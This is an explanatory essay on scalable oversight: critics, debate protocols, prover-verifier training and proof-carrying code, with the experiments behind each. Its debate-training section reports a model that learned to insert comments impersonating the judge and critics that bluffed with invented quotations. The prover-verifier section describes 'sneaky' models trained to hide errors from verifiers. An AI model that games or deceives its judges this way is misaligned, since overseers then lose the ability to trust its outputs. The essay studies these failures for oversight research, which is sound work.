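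There is better evidence on how critics affect judges when the judges are models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The judge received either the proposer's defense of its solution alone or that defense plus the assessment of a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer.

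The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In those pairs, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rejection rate for correct ones hardly changed. A developer would want this improvement because reward hacking depends on the judge accepting errors.

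In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge became much less likely to check the solution itself after seeing the critique. The judge reported the critic's disagreement as an opinion instead of testing the claim. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both failures combined a weak critic with a judge that checked less, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. But developers could measure both the critic's ability to recognise wrong solutions and the judge's tendency to check them before relying on a critic.

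### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two models defend opposite answers to a question and can attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge decides which answer is right. In training, the winner earns the reward. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weaknesses.

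This can save the judge work. For example, suppose a ledger lists about a million payments. One model, Ann, claims that they add up to £5 million, and another, Ben, says that they don't.

1. Ann states a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge confirms that the two add up to £5 million.
2. Ben picks the half whose total he says is wrong.
3. Ann splits that half in two and states a total for each part, and they repeat the process.
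4. After 20 rounds only one payment is left, and the judge looks it up.

If Ann's original total is wrong, at least one of her two figures must be wrong at every stage, so Ben can always pick a wrong one. If all her figures are right, Ben loses whatever he picks. The judge can therefore reach the right verdict about a million payments by doing 20 additions and looking up one payment, provided Ben can add up the ledger himself.

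The mathematical result behind debate generalises this. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, a debate between two perfect players can answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge works only in polynomial time. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a 40-move game. With 30 options at every turn, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible games, far too many to check. But the debaters can play a single game, in which the one who claims that the first player can force a win plays first. If the claim is true, that debater can win whatever the opponent does, and the judge only has to see who wins.

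Interactive proofs cover the same problems using one prover, but the verifier needs a formal expression to calculate with. A debate can end in any small question the judge can answer, such as whether a quoted sentence supports a claim. This makes debate easier to apply to ordinary arguments, although the theorem's guarantee holds only if the judge answers the small question correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

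The other large assumption is that the debaters play perfectly. In a difficult game, the honest debater may have to explore an enormous number of possible continuations to reply perfectly. No real model could do that, so a true answer could lose because its defender couldn't work out the right reply.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the work the honest debater must do. According to Elasky and colleagues, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

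Debate applies to questions that a person could settle by following a manageable procedure, given time to make every judgement in it. Suppose we want to know how many of 10,000 medical papers report a certain side effect. One debater, Ann, reads them all and publishes a verdict on each. The other, Ben, also reads them and points to a verdict he says is wrong, and a human judge reads only that paper. The honest debater has to read all 10,000, which is feasible for a model.

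This works because Ben can follow the same procedure as Ann and see where she departed from it. But many arguments don't come from a procedure that an opponent can repeat. Ann might offer a 1,000-step proof of a conclusion that Ben has good reason to think is false. One step is wrong, but neither can tell which. If Ben picks a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and if he misses it, the judge will probably side with Ann.

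This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Ann doesn't need to know where the error is, and training can reward her for producing such arguments if they win debates. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because some true conclusions need long arguments, and Ben would also fail to find an error in a sound one. The ledger debate avoided this problem because Ben could always calculate which half was wrong.

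In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Ben no longer has to find the error. Ann, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Ben, the estimator, gives a probability for each. To win, Ann has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, which she may do by breaking that claim down further.

In the example, Ben could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Ben can therefore doubt the conclusion without saying which step is wrong. Ann can't easily show that any one of his estimates is wrong, because she doesn't know where the error is either.

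The guarantee depends on stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. An argument with 1,000 essential steps is far from stable, since raising each estimate from 99.9% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. An honest prover with a true claim therefore has to find an argument that still holds when its parts are slightly in doubt. If the only argument for a true claim is long and fragile, the claim may be rejected. The protocol gives up some completeness to protect against arguments that nobody can refute.

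### Debate in experiments

In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could read it too. Elasky and colleagues say this suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence rather than making a visible answer easier to check.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again.

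Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When they heard from only one model, which argued for an assigned answer that might be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the opposing argument seems to matter. But 57.6% is still low, because guessing between two statements would be right half the time. Groups that combined their verdicts in a weighted vote did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

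Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test didn't support a real difference. Model judges had mixed results. When they weren't told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Using several model judges didn't significantly improve group accuracy.

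These experiments used finished models, so they don't show whether debate still works when models are trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The training didn't use the true answers, so the researchers could use them afterwards to measure how far the judge's verdicts had drifted from the truth.

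Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic. If the judge gave the solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the impersonation didn't appear. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two baselines.

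With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak through many more training steps, which matters more than the two-point gain at the peak. Without true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may stop training too late. Debate made stopping late much less damaging. This is the best direct evidence that making answers easier to check can slow the decline that Goodhart's law predicts during training.

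Getting this result took some care, because the critic is rewarded for winning whether or not the solution is wrong. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because length swayed the judge. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did. Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

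They also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and the model became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a single critique. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable benefit from replies. Their models weren't being trained to win, so a reply may be most useful once critics have learned to mislead.

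There is still little evidence from training. Kenton and colleagues describe another experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics problems, which have exact answers even if training doesn't use them. A judge may find it much harder to recognise plausible falsehoods in a debate about policy or alignment research.

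### Training answers for a weaker reader

Prover-verifier training changes how the generator writes. Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not encourage it to keep its working readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4-family models this way on school mathematics. As training went on, the solutions became more accurate but longer, and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

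Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained the model to convince a much smaller one:

1. Train the small verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Reward the large model, in a "helpful" role, for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier.
3. Reward it, in a "sneaky" role, for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

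The sneaky role searches for solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts, so that the next version of the verifier can learn to reject them. Over several rounds, sneaky models needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and in less time, which was surprising because nobody had trained the model on human judgements of clarity.

Training the model to be checkable lowered its accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of 60% for the model trained to be checkable and 80% for the one trained only to be correct. A 20-point drop would be a very large loss for a company selling a mathematics assistant.

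Leike suggested in his 2024 talk that this happened because the model had to do its thinking in the same text that the verifier read. He said it might do better if it could work freely first and then write a clear solution. Kim and Lee tried something similar with two models. They trained a solver only for accuracy, and a translator then rewrote its solutions for a small verifier without changing the final answer. Training rewarded the translator for being convincing when the solver was right and penalized it for being convincing when the solver was wrong.

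The solver answered 57.0% of school mathematics problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single model trained with roughly the method Kirchner and colleagues used reached only 22.3%. Dividing the work nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy in this test, but the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also point out that the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may have caused part of its loss of accuracy.

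Both experiments needed the correct answers during training, to reward the helpful and sneaky roles and to teach the verifier, so the method can't be used directly on questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers could train on questions with known answers and hope that clear writing carries over to questions without them, but neither experiment tested this.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the model stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky model can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings.

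Their definition of soundness covers only attacks by models of the same family, and they could test only a few such attacks. The training also produces a model that is good at hiding errors. In a pilot study whose design they consider flawed, people became worse at recognising the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. The training may therefore have made people more vulnerable to a model trying to deceive them, even though it made the helpful solutions easier to check.

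### Proofs and the cost of specifications

The strictest option is to accept work only if it comes with a proof that a computer can check. The customer writes a specification, the generator supplies a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the pair. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. As with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the customer doesn't have to trust the generator or understand the proof.

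The customer has to write the specification. Suppose the customer wants a program that sorts names and requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a model could supply a valid proof that it does. The customer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input. Sorting needs only these two conditions, but a payroll program needs rules for tax bands, sick pay, part-time staff and people who leave mid-month.

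The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, reported in 2009 that its main specification took about four months of one person's work. Proving that the 8,700-line program met its specification took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools. If models can now write such proofs, most of that effort disappears, but people still have to write the specification until that can be reliably automated too. The proof also depends on the hardware and the compiler working correctly.

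The more often people can reuse a specification, the less work it takes per program. A rule such as "never write outside the memory you were given" applies to almost any program, so somebody can write it once, have several experts examine it, and use it thousands of times. But checking that a payroll program pays people correctly requires a separate specification, which may take longer to write than an ordinary version of the program.

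It is also harder to say who should check the specification. A payroll manager knows the rules but probably can't read Lean, while a Lean specialist may not know many of the exceptions. A model could translate the manager's description, but benchmark translations have often contained errors that the proof checker couldn't detect. The manager and the specialist can test the specification on past payslips, or ask for proofs of properties it should have, such as that pay is never negative. No checker can confirm that the specification includes everything the company wants, because there is no other complete record of what the company wants.

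Many outputs are claims about the world, for which no formal proof exists. Reddy and Karmakar's example is the claim that a certain drug target is promising. They propose that a model state such claims as probabilities and be scored when the outcome is known, using a rule that rewards honest estimates. One such rule sets the penalty at (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, exaggerating raises the expected penalty. If a model's actual estimate is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

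Outcomes often take years, so Reddy and Karmakar would use a second model to predict them and give a provisional reward. This prediction is another proxy. They would correct it as outcomes arrived, but the generator could exploit its errors until then. They tested parts of the idea on small programming tasks, where outcomes are immediate. In these tests, correcting a judge's average error did not make the judge harder to fool, and it made some of the worst deceptions more successful.

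### What each method leaves unchecked

| Method | What it assumes | What the checker examines | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | The critic finds flaws that people can confirm | Each reported flaw | Flaws that the critic misses or doesn't report |
| Debate | The honest side can afford to win, and the judge is right about the disputed point | The arguments or one disputed step | Arguments nobody can refute, and tricks that sway the judge |
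| Prover-verifier training | Correct answers exist for training, and people can follow what a small model can | A written solution | Errors unlike those the sneaky model tried |
| Proof-carrying work | Somebody can state the goal formally | Every step of the proof | Anything the specification leaves out |

Developers can narrow some of these gaps by combining methods. For example, a critic could search for useless programs that meet a specification, such as the sorting program that returns an empty list. Anyone could confirm that such a program passes the checker, and it would reveal the missing condition. If the critic found none, developers could trust the specification somewhat more, but it could still omit a condition that neither they nor the critic had thought of.
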